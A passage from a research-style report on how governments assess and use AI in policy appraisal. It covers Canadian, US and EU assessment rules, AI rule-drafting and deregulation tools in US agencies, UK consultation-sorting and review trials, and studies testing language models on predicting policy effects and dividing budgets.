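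Reclassification is harder to judge. The two energy department systems were Microsoft's Copilot office assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, both at a national laboratory. If staff use them to summarise meetings, they are probably not a principal basis for anything important, and the new label is right. The same assistant becomes high-impact if someone relies on it to decide who gets access to a service. An agency therefore has to track what people ask a general-purpose assistant, which is much harder than listing its software.

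FedScoop also found one waiver, in which the energy department exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review. The department did not need a waiver because it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

These results show who filled in the fields, but they don't measure the quality of the assessments. The memo requires agencies to publish lists of AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not the assessments themselves. An outsider can read the Canadian employment insurance form and find its contradictions in an afternoon. The 90 assessments at Veterans Affairs may be much better, but the public cannot check them the same way.

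### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to social security, before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about public benefits, jobs and policing, but exempts systems that help run critical infrastructure.

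The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the harm they might suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to a national regulator. It doesn't have to estimate benefits or compare alternatives.

A principled reason for leaving these out is that a public body cannot justify discrimination by showing that it saves money. But EU law allows governments to limit many rights when the limit is necessary and proportionate. To judge whether it is, an official has to know what the system achieves and whether a less intrusive option would achieve the same. Comparing alternatives would therefore help even in an assessment concerned only with rights.

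This assessment is not yet mandatory. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

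*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls for public participation in these assessments and funding for it. It also calls for regulators to review the assessments before harm occurs and for people to be able to challenge the results. Early review would matter most, because Article 27 requires an organisation to notify the regulator but not to wait for its approval.

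The best practical evidence so far comes from the Netherlands, where public bodies have tried out a similar form, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends that organisations share more of the work, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. It also found a strong need for a community where organisations could exchange experience.

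Sharing assessments could save a lot of effort. If 50 municipalities buy the same software, they don't need 50 separate studies of its training data. Each would still have to assess its own use, since one may use a score to offer help and another to select people for fraud checks. Article 27 already lets an organisation rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, which is sensible as long as the organisation checks that the cases are similar.

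The Dutch report also recommends that the government clarify how the form relates to other impact, risk and compliance assessments, use terms such as "fundamental rights" consistently, and explore aligning the form with Article 27. A municipality may have to describe the same system several times for different purposes. Officials who have to answer many similar questions may repeat the same answer, as the repeated paragraph in the employment insurance form suggests.

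### Tools that only advise

A vendor or agency can always describe an AI adviser as one input among many. The three sets of rules treat that description differently:

| AI adviser | Canada | United States | EU (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts benefit claims for officers | Covered | Covered if officers rely mainly on the result | Probably covered |
| Marks fractures on X-rays for a doctor | Probably not covered, since a diagnosis is not an administrative decision | Probably covered | Not covered if it is high-risk only as a medical device |
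| Recommends a £10 charge for missed appointments | Not covered, since the decision is not about one client | Covered only if the advice is a principal basis for the decision | Not covered, since it is not a listed use |

Canada's rule is the clearest because it expressly includes tools that assist a decision-maker. In the United States, Veterans Affairs classes technology that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast exams as high-impact, so a tool can count as high-impact even when a doctor makes the decision.

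The "a principal basis" test is hard to apply because an agency must do so before launch, while the answer depends on how people behave afterwards. Doctors did little to correct the US care-management software's scores, so in practice the scores were plainly a principal basis for decisions. Clinicians in Kenya, by contrast, fully followed only a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts. An official who had read only the two product descriptions might have guessed the opposite, because AI Consult gives far more detailed advice.

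An agency could check its guess after a few months by recording how often people depart from the advice. Staff may agree with a tool because it is right, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test would be to have some staff decide the same cases without seeing the advice and count how many outcomes differ.

In the EU, a system on the Annex III list can be exempted from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The company that supplies the system decides whether the exemption applies. In the text of the 2026 amendments, the Council of the European Union (2026) confirms that the company must still document its reasons before the system goes on sale or into use, and that national authorities should be able to request them. If the company wrongly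 exempts a system, the public body that buys it may never carry out an Article 27 assessment.

AI advice on the charge for missed appointments falls outside two of the three sets of rules, and possibly the third, because the rules mostly concern decisions about individuals. An official who asks a chatbot to compare policy options may therefore face fewer checks than one who uses software to sort a queue, even though advice on a general rule can affect far more people than advice on one claim.

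### Compared with a regulatory impact analysis

| | Regulatory impact analysis | Canada's form | US assessment | EU assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives considered | Several, usually from mild to strict | Whether the department considered options without automation, and why it rejected them | The existing process | Not required |
| Benefits estimated | Yes, in money where possible | Expected change in performance | Expected benefit, in figures or words, and savings | Not required |
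| Groups shown | Who gains and who loses | Worst-affected clients; performance by group | Effects on civil rights; data on protected groups where relevant | Groups likely to be affected and harms to them |
| Uncertainty stated | Yes, with probabilities for the largest rules | "Unsure" allowed for some answers | No range required | No range required |
| Outside review | White House office, and sometimes the courts | At least one expert from level II | A reviewer inside the agency | Regulator notified, but no approval needed |
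| Publication | Yes | Whole form | List of uses and summaries of waivers | Summary in an EU database, with exceptions such as policing |

The comparison is a little unfair to the three newer procedures, which are mainly meant to find risky systems and attach safeguards to them. A full cost-benefit analysis of every entry in Canada's register would waste a great deal of money. But the most important gap, which could be filled cheaply, is that none of the three requires an agency to estimate how many mistakes a system will make, how much harm each will do, and how the total harm compares with the system's benefits.

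The employment insurance department could have done this in a few lines. Suppose an officer's recalculation costs $20, and one in ten claims the model closes should have been changed. Closing 1,000 claims saves $20,000 but leaves 100 mistakes, so the saving outweighs the harm only if the average mistake does less than $200 of it. The department has the payment records it needs to estimate the average harm.

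It would also have to decide what counts as harm. As with the cuts to US food aid, an ordinary cost-benefit total would count unpaid benefits as a transfer, so the claimants' losses need a separate line. If the law entitles each claimant to the correct amount, the department may have no right to trade those losses against staff time.

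## AI that drafts rules and checks appraisals: US and UK agencies

Canada, the United States and the European Union require assessments mostly for AI systems that help officials decide individual cases, but officials also use AI to work on general rules. The US Transportation Department plans to have a language model write draft regulations, and another American tool picks out existing regulations to repeal. British departments use AI to sort the public's responses to their proposals, and the committee that checks their impact assessments has tried using AI to review them.

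### A draft rule in twenty minutes

In December 2025, more than 100 US Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google Gemini. ProPublica revealed the department's plan to draft rules with it the next month, using department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule and the reasons for it. One employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the words that would become law.

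That text matters most to an appraiser, who can't estimate the cost of a rule on train brakes without knowing which trains it covers and how often a railway must inspect them. The presenter thought Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and was not very worried about invented facts, because staff would catch them.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to take a rule from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA's review, in 30 days. He told colleagues that rules needed only to be "good enough". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department has also lost many of the people who would check the drafts. Since Trump returned to office, its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by nearly 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers.

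The plan may be smaller than it sounds. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, and one called it marketing. Still, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. It does not appear to have since identified the rule or said whether it has met the 30-day target.

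Other agencies seem to be using AI mainly on public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reported in August 2026 that several, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using or testing it for this.

### SweetREX and the default of deletion

Christopher Sweet, an associate of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), created SweetREX, a tool for "regulation extermination", the term used in its slides. DOGE presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained the tool's guides and slides through freedom of information requests.

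SweetREX compares each section of a department's regulations with the statute behind it. It then recommends in a spreadsheet that staff keep the section, delete it or delete part of it, and staff mark whether they agree. The tool drafts the proposal, groups the public's comments by argument and, once staff have picked the arguments to include, writes the final rule.

HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) lists nine grounds for deletion. Four concern legal authority, such as whether a section goes beyond the best reading of the statute. One covers sections that only repeat the statute, and another racial classifications. The other three concern effects: costs to private parties that appear to outweigh public benefits, obstacles to innovation or growth, and burdens on small businesses.

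SweetREX therefore makes a rough cost-benefit judgement, but the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes and other legal documents. Those documents would not show how many tenants a safety rule protects or what it costs their landlords. DOGE promised a "basic economic impact" with the draft documents and a more complex one in a month or so, by which time staff would already have chosen what to delete.

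The instructions also favour deletion as "the default case". An employee must write three or four sentences to keep a section that the tool marks as unnecessary, but only about one to delete a section that the tool would keep. In an ordinary appraisal, anyone who wants to repeal a rule has to show that repeal would be better than keeping it.

According to the slides, SweetREX cuts lawyers' work on each section from 30 hours to 1.2. Both totals include no time for researching what the statute requires and selecting what to keep. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports another estimate, that staff now need about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments and would need 2.4 with SweetREX. Thirty-six hours is 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department was trying to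 finish quickly.

It is still unclear whether HUD used SweetREX. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public list of AI uses does not include the tool. Public Citizen, which opposes using AI in rulemaking, says there was a plan to extend SweetREX to other agencies. Democracy Forward has sued HUD and three other agencies for records on AI and deregulation. The most useful records would be completed spreadsheets, because they would show how often staff rejected the tool's recommendations and why. HUD does not appear to have released a count of these rejections, so the public has no error rate for SweetREX.

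### The analysis that a fast draft still needs

An agency's duties to analyse a rule do not change when a model writes it. A rule with large effects still needs the analysis that Circular A-4 describes. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, normally requires an agency to publish its proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and give reasons for its decision.

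These duties apply to repeals too. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department for scrapping a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. A tool that offers "keep", "delete" and "partial delete" would not have suggested requiring airbags alone either.

Some deletions could avoid most of this scrutiny. The full analysis applies only to large rules, so an agency that made 200 separate deletions, each with effects of $1 million a year, might never have to prepare one. SweetREX also drafts each repeal as a direct final rule, which takes effect without a normal round of comments unless someone objects. HUD's guide reserves this route for changes unlikely to be controversial, but the employee may have to judge that from the tool's summary alone.

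Faster drafting could leave more or less time for analysis, depending on the deadline. Suppose a safety rule takes 300 days to reach OIRA, with 60 days for writing and 240 for gathering evidence and comparing options. If Gemini does the writing in a day and the department keeps its old schedule, the analysts gain 59 days. If the department imposes a 30-day limit, they have 29 days instead of 240. Even without such a limit, EPA had no time to simulate how pollution would spread for its 2024 turbine proposal.

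If a complete draft arrives too early, managers may also ask analysts to defend it instead of comparing it with alternatives. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Broughel, who studies regulation at a think tank, wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. He is responding to the law scholar Nick Caputo, who agrees that incentives matter but is more hopeful about what advanced AI could do for bureaucracies.

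There is a good case for writing rules faster. The hypothetical pollution rule in Circular A-4 prevents 19 deaths a year, so finishing it six months sooner would save nine or ten lives. Supporters also expect AI to free lawyers for harder work and strengthen agencies' technical skills. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests AI could help agencies review old rules and find duplication, and that machine-readable rules would help people find the parts that affect them.

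Former officials quoted by SEJ warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. If AI saves six months on a rule but a defeat in court delays it by two years, hurried work that raises the chance of defeat by 25 percentage points would cancel the expected time savings. Careful drafting may therefore bring a life-saving rule into effect sooner.

### Nobody knows which rules AI wrote

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that the public and the courts cannot tell which rules a model wrote. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) outlines her argument. To challenge an agency's use of AI, someone must first know about it, but agencies do not acknowledge using AI for specific rules, and AI-written text can pass undetected. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless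 there is clear evidence otherwise.

Dooling accepts that the public has never known which employee, contractor or lobbyist supplied a given sentence in a rule. She thinks this was tolerable while people could assume the agency controlled the result. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI removes it. She agrees that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but wants people to make the policy decisions.

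When a judge can see errors in a rule's reasoning, a court can strike the rule down whoever wrote it. But courts also want to know whether the agency actually considered the problem. A long, careful preamble used to be reasonable evidence that someone had, but a model can write an equally careful preamble for the opposite decision. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, likewise warn that greater efficiency may reduce transparency.

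Readers of a rule drafted with AI need to know whether the model corrected grammar, chose the options or supplied the cost figures, and what staff changed. A sentence saying only "we used AI" would not help much, since it might soon appear in every rule. SweetREX's spreadsheet would be a good record of the model's role and the staff's changes, because each row has space for the tool's recommendation, the employee's answer and the reason. The instructions to the model, which ran to more than 8,000 words, would be just as useful, but HUD appears to have withheld them under an exemption for internal deliberations.

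In a May memo for Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that federal agencies should not use AI in rulemaking at all, even if they disclose it. A ban would rule out useful work, such as searching old rules for duplication, and would be hard to enforce if nobody can detect AI-written text.

### Sorting the public's answers in Britain

UK departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult reads the answers to each question and proposes a list of themes, such as "nationalisation" or "climate resilience". Policy staff edit and approve the list, and a language model then marks which themes appear in each answer.

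Consult's best-known use was in a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government says this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

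The job was easier than these figures suggest. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four organised campaigns. Two of those campaigns, totalling 4,146 responses, did not follow the Commission's questions, so it considered them separately. Its experts also read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually. Consult may therefore have sorted fewer than 50,000 responses, and the Commission did not rely on it for many of the most detailed ones.

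To measure accuracy, the Incubator compares Consult's themes with a human reviewer's, using an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found + 1 ÷ share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted)

If a reviewer marks two themes and Consult finds only one of them, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.67.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits and is the most thorough test of the tool, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 answers. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated a smaller Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The UK's transport department built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute and tested it in Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The results are:

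| Evaluation | AI compared with a reviewer | Two reviewers compared | Reviewers saw the AI's themes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | | Yes |
| Consult, water review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Consult, benefits campaign, first test | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Consult, benefits campaign, later test | 0.86 | | Yes |
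| Transport department's tool, past data | 0.75 | | No |
| Transport department's tool, live use | 0.93 | | Yes |

In most of these tests, Consult agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. But a reviewer who sees boxes already ticked and has hundreds more answers to check will probably leave many of the boxes unchanged. The transport department's tool scored 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers and 0.75 when they worked independently. The two tests used different data, so seeing the answers may explain only part of the gap. In an early test described by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, Consult chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time. Two human reviewers did so 70% to 73% of the time, but they made procedural mistakes, such as skipping an answer, in almost 2.5% of cases, while Consult made none.

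The government's announcement also overstates Consult's advantage over human reviewers. It says that Consult matched one or both groups of water reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This comparison gives Consult two chances to match but each group only one. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* gives a fairer figure. It reports that reviewers left 64% to 69% of Consult's answers unchanged, which is still better than 55%, but by much less.

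Campaigns supplied 96% of the water responses, so the campaign results deserve more attention. In the benefits consultation, Consult's score on campaign answers roughly doubled between the two tests, which the Incubator found encouraging. Such a large increase could mean that the tool had improved, or that the score depends heavily on who is reviewing and how readily they accept a suggestion.

### Rare arguments

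Consult performed equally well for disabled and non-disabled people in the benefits consultation, but that does not show whether it detects unusual arguments. The Incubator's check on the ranking of themes excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers. If a question had 5,000 answers, the check would leave out an argument that 240 people made. Reviewers also added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult missed themes more often than it included wrong ones.

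Leaving out rare themes makes sense for an official who wants to know what most people think, but an appraiser needs them because a single respondent may point out an indirect effect that nobody in the department has considered. If one hospital clerk explains that a £10 charge would make dialysis patients stop booking, that answer is more useful to the appraisal than a thousand answers saying that the charge is unfair.

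The traditional method can also miss rare arguments. Analysts often build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and an argument that 1% of people make has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200. Consult uses every response to generate its themes. The transport department's tool adds a separate step to look for rare themes, but without help it still found only about 75% of the themes that people had identified.

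Computer Weekly reports that the transport department also warned that a model may do worse on answers in poor English or slang. The department found no such difference across the groups it could observe.

The Government Digital Service reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. It plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Staff on one of the smaller consultations, with 800 responses, found that they still had to read every response to write the report. DSIT has also acknowledged legal concerns about whether departments that use AI read and consider all responses properly.

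### An AI reviewer that objects too much or too little

Consult sorts evidence before a department finishes its appraisal. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) has tried AI at a later stage. The Committee is a public body that gives opinions on the quality of departments' impact assessments, the British counterpart of regulatory impact analyses.

AI worked well on routine tasks. It produced usable minutes, searched hundreds of past opinions faster and more thoroughly than staff could, and wrote acceptable first drafts in the Committee's style. The Committee based this assessment on its experience and gave no error rates.

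Judging the quality of an assessment was much harder. Staff wrote a master prompt, a long set of standing instructions, but struggled to decide how critical the model should be. It objected to everything when the instructions were strict and missed real gaps when they were lenient. The right level of strictness also varied with the quality of the assessment.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose 30 of 100 assessments have a serious gap:

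| Setting | Gaps found | Gaps missed | Sound assessments wrongly criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 28 | 2 | 50 |
| Lenient | 12 | 18 | 4 |

The strict setting finds 16 more gaps and raises 46 more false objections. If an expert can dismiss each false objection in two hours, this takes less than six hours of expert time per extra gap, which is worthwhile if a gap could lead to a bad national rule. The Committee could choose a setting this way, using past opinions to count the mistakes. But the calculation holds only if the expert stays alert, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop looking closely.

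The Committee also found that AI could check whether an assessment followed the Green Book's method, but not whether its assumptions were defensible. For the £10 hospital charge, a model could confirm that the assessment has a baseline, several options and a switching value of 500 recovered appointments, but it could not establish whether the charge would recover 1,000. Rejecting PenTAG's assumption about hip operations likewise took people who knew how hospitals work.

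This finding is a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The Committee said human judgement was needed "at least for now". A current model with access to hospital records and earlier trials could probably challenge many assumptions. It would still struggle when the deciding fact is not written down anywhere, such as how a particular clinic handles patients who cannot pay.

The Committee is also considering training a model on its past opinions, though it admits that the model may only learn to imitate their style. It might also let departments submit drafts for automatic comments before the formal review. That would catch simple errors while they are easy to fix, but departments could learn to tailor their drafts to the tool. The Committee could guard against this by keeping some of the formal review's checks out of the tool.

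### Which mistakes a person can still catch

| Role of the AI | Mistakes that a later reader can usually see | Mistakes that a later reader can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Author (Gemini, SweetREX) | Missing regulatory text, an invented court case, a misquoted statute | An option that nobody considered |
| Sorter of evidence (Consult) | The wrong theme on an answer that someone rereads | An argument that has no theme of its own |
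| Reviewer (the Committee's prompt) | An objection that makes no sense | A weak assumption that drew no objection |

Proofreading can catch mistakes in the text of an AI's draft, but to notice omissions, a person has to do part of the work without the AI. An official can list the options before seeing a draft, and a reviewer can read some assessments before seeing the model's comments. In a consultation, an official who reads 300 randomly chosen responses has a 95% chance of seeing an argument that 1% of respondents make, and this takes five hours at a minute per response.

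Involving people in the middle of the process also helps. Consult's users approve the themes before the model sorts the answers, so adding a missing theme at that point takes almost no effort. The Scottish evaluation found this step mentally demanding, which suggests that departments should set aside time for it. The Transportation Department's presenter put staff at the end of the process, where they would correct a finished document.

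The checks weaken if AI takes over more than one role. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes an extreme case in which a model chooses what to regulate, writes the justification and rebuts the public's comments, while officials barely check its work. An official at the Transportation Department predicted that people will end up overseeing "AI-to-AI interactions". If the same model drafts a rule and reviews it, the review may well miss whatever the draft left out.

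OIRA would still read the drafts, but if agencies send it twice as many and its staff does not grow, each draft gets half the attention.

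## Tests of how well language models foresee the effects of policies

To appraise a policy, an AI adviser has to predict how people will respond and who will gain or lose, then decide how much each effect matters. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work, mostly in 2026. They usually compare the models' answers with expert opinions, official documents or existing budgets, because measured effects are scarce, as they were for EPA's health forecasts. A model may therefore score well just by agreeing with what people already think.

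### Indirect effects in 96 policies

*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, August 2026) presents a benchmark specifically for indirect effects, built from 96 real policies in areas from housing to finance. Shu rated each policy for its direct benefit, the government's capacity to carry it out, and seven possible problems, such as gaming, capture by organised interests, and burdens that shift onto people less able to bear them. Each policy also has one of four recommended actions (implement, modify, pilot or block), with 24 policies per action.

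The benchmark scores a method like this:

score = 0.42 × share of side effects found + 0.34 × closeness to the recommended action + 0.14 × exact match with that action + 0.10 × control of burdens

| Method | Score | Side effects found | Exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit reasoning | 0.683 | 0.508 | 0.708 |
| "Generic LLM critique" | 0.770 | 0.663 | 0.750 |
| Risk register (a structured list of risks) | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
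| Causal loops (tracing how effects feed back) | 0.879 | 0.785 | 0.948 |
| Shu's simulator | 0.945 | 0.975 | 0.875 |

The simulator is a fixed rule, not a language model. It uses Shu's ratings to calculate which problems to flag and which action to recommend. Shu names no language model, and the "generic LLM critique" also seems to be a fixed rule.

The simulator scores 0.066 higher than the causal-loop method. Its whole lead comes from finding more side effects, which adds 0.080 to its score, while the causal-loop method is better at choosing the action. In a separate check, the simulator found every important problem by flagging all seven possible problems for every policy, but only 42% of those warnings were right. When Shu limited it to three warnings per policy, it found 85% of the important problems, and 68% of its warnings were right.

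The bigger limitation is that Shu wrote the ratings the simulator uses. Someone who rates a policy as highly vulnerable to gaming has already foreseen that problem. For the £10 hospital charge, someone would have to enter that the fee shifts a burden onto patients with dementia before the simulator could flag a risk to them. Shu acknowledges that independent experts need to code the benchmark's cases, since the only second check was internal and covered 32 of them.

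The result suggests that an official who considers each type of problem separately will notice more problems than one who only compares costs and benefits. To test a language model, researchers could give it the policy descriptions without the ratings and compare its warnings with those of independent experts.

### Who gains and who loses from AI policies

In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested language models on PolicyCast, their dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. They gave the models information from before each decision and asked whether the policy would pass, which groups it would affect, and whether each group would benefit or suffer.

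Many policy simulations give every interest group its own AI agent. Le and colleagues compared that design with a single prompt asking about all the groups at once. They used 153 policies, 34 roles such as chipmakers, and three models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They scored predictions of benefit and harm with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. A model that always gave the more common answer would therefore score poorly. In one of their test sets, it would be right 62% of the time but score only 0.38.

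The single prompt scored higher than the separate agents with all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 on benefit and harm and by 0.05 to 0.14 on which groups the policy would affect. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. The single prompt probably did better because a model that considers every group together can compare them, which helps when a policy moves an advantage from one group to another.

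Past examples also helped more than detailed profiles of each actor. Sixteen earlier cases with known answers improved the benefit-and-harm scores in eight of nine setups, while the profiles cut DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45. An official who wants to know who would lose from a new rule should probably give the AI adviser some similar past rules instead of asking it to play the part of a small business owner.

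Training on earlier policies helped most. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.85 on benefit and harm in a test that used 12 broad groups, at least 0.17 more than much larger models without such training. The model scored only 0.62 on identifying which groups a policy affects. This is a serious weakness in an adviser because a reader may never notice that a group is missing.

Models that predicted whether each of 99 bills would pass from its text had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on adopted and failed bills) of 0.80. They scored below a rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one, which reached 0.86. When the models were also given earlier events, their score rose to 0.89.

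The reference answers for benefit and harm are less reliable than those for passage. For the 34 roles, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the answers from the expert analyses, so a prediction counts as correct if it agrees with Claude's extraction of published opinion. Two people who labeled a different sample of 90 cases agreed on 72% of the labels, and on 95% when both saw a clear benefit or harm. Some of the models may also have learned the outcomes in training.

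The models in the main comparison are old, too. GPT-3.5's training data stop in 2021, and the other two models' data stop around 2024. Newer models may gain less from a single prompt, so anyone designing a simulation now should repeat the comparison first.

### The official reasons for Romanian bills

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six newer models 15 Romanian bills and asked each model to write the explanatory memorandum for each bill, which sets out the official reasons for it. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5 for closeness to the real memorandum. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

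The models did best on routine bills, such as those putting EU directives into Romanian law, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on bills that depended on local politics. One that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93, and the models invented plausible reasons for bills like it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for getting the facts right, and its errors included made-up article numbers. A busy legislator could easily miss such errors in an otherwise competent document.

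The scores are probably too high. The judge never gave less than 3, and it tended to score longer answers higher, which the better models wrote. Fifteen bills is also a small sample.

Even a perfect score would provide little evidence that a model can foresee a policy's effects, because a memorandum contains the case for a bill. A model that reproduced it exactly would repeat the promised effects, including any that did not occur. An appraiser would find a model more useful if it identified what the memorandum left out, but this test would give that model a lower score.

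### Dividing a social budget

Whatever effects it predicts, an AI adviser also has to decide how much each one matters. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. In April 2026 they put the same question to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 six times for each country, then compared the answers with approximate figures for real spending:

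| Area | Average of the four models | Actual spending, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets a lot of attention, more than they reflect government accounts. That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap in pensions because the models also had to fund education and justice, which the reference shares do not list. If a quarter of the budget went to areas missing from the reference, a model that copied real spending would give pensions about 32%. The models' average for Spain is still less than half of that.

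Actual spending isn't a correct answer either, since governments spend heavily on pensions partly because of promises they made decades ago. The prompt for Spain mentioned a housing crisis and high youth unemployment, so a person might also have moved money towards housing and jobs, but the researchers did not ask any people to do the task.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o allocated 7.9% of Spain's budget to pensions and Claude Sonnet 4 allocated 25.6%, a gap of $69 billion in a budget of $390 billion. Given the same prompt repeatedly, DeepSeek allocated between 7% and 24% to health in Spain. A minister who asked once would not know that another model, or a second attempt, might change the allocation by tens of billions of dollars. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

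### Which rule of fairness a model applies

The budget study shows what models chose but not which principle they followed. To find out, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same puzzles that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In one, you are one of four pirates sharing treasure worth $236 to you, and your share is worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, so your share passes a test called proportionality. But if another pirate's share is worth $80 to you, the division fails a stricter test, envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefers someone else's share.

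When models could see everyone's share, most were stricter than people, accepting envy-free divisions more often and other divisions less often. Models agreed with individual human answers only 55% to 67% of the time. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed 61% of the time, less than the much smaller Phi-4, so a more capable model is not necessarily closer to people's views. Strictness can do harm, because a perfectly fair division of indivisible things often doesn't exist, and an adviser that accepts nothing less may reject a compromise that everyone would accept.

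The rule the models used also depended on the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three of the models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly checked it for proportionality or envy, but when asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain. Another model classified this reasoning, and a second classifier agreed fairly well with its labels.

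The pirate puzzles are very different from health budgeting. They leave out need and merit, and each model judged its own share instead of dividing things among other people. The human participants also came mostly from the United States and Canada. Still, if a small change in the task can change the rule a model uses, an official should know which rule an AI adviser has used. Han and colleagues recommend asking the model to report it.

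### Why an unstated weight matters

Suppose a hospital can fund one of two schemes. The first saves £50,000 in travel costs for patients with half the median income, and the second saves £100,000 for patients with the median income. Without weighting for income, the second is better. With the Green Book's weight of 2.46 for the poorer group, the first is worth £123,000 and is better. An AI adviser could recommend either in a sensible-sounding paragraph. If it states its weight, the hospital's manager can see that the choice depends on whether a pound is worth more than twice as much to the poorer patients, and can disagree.

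Unstated weights may also influence people who would reject those weights if they saw them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe a 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which participants divided a public budget before and after talking to a politically biased model. Participants moved towards the model's preferences even when these conflicted with their own politics.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, put the weights in plain view. They built a system that looks for good combinations of measures against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. It scores each combination like this:

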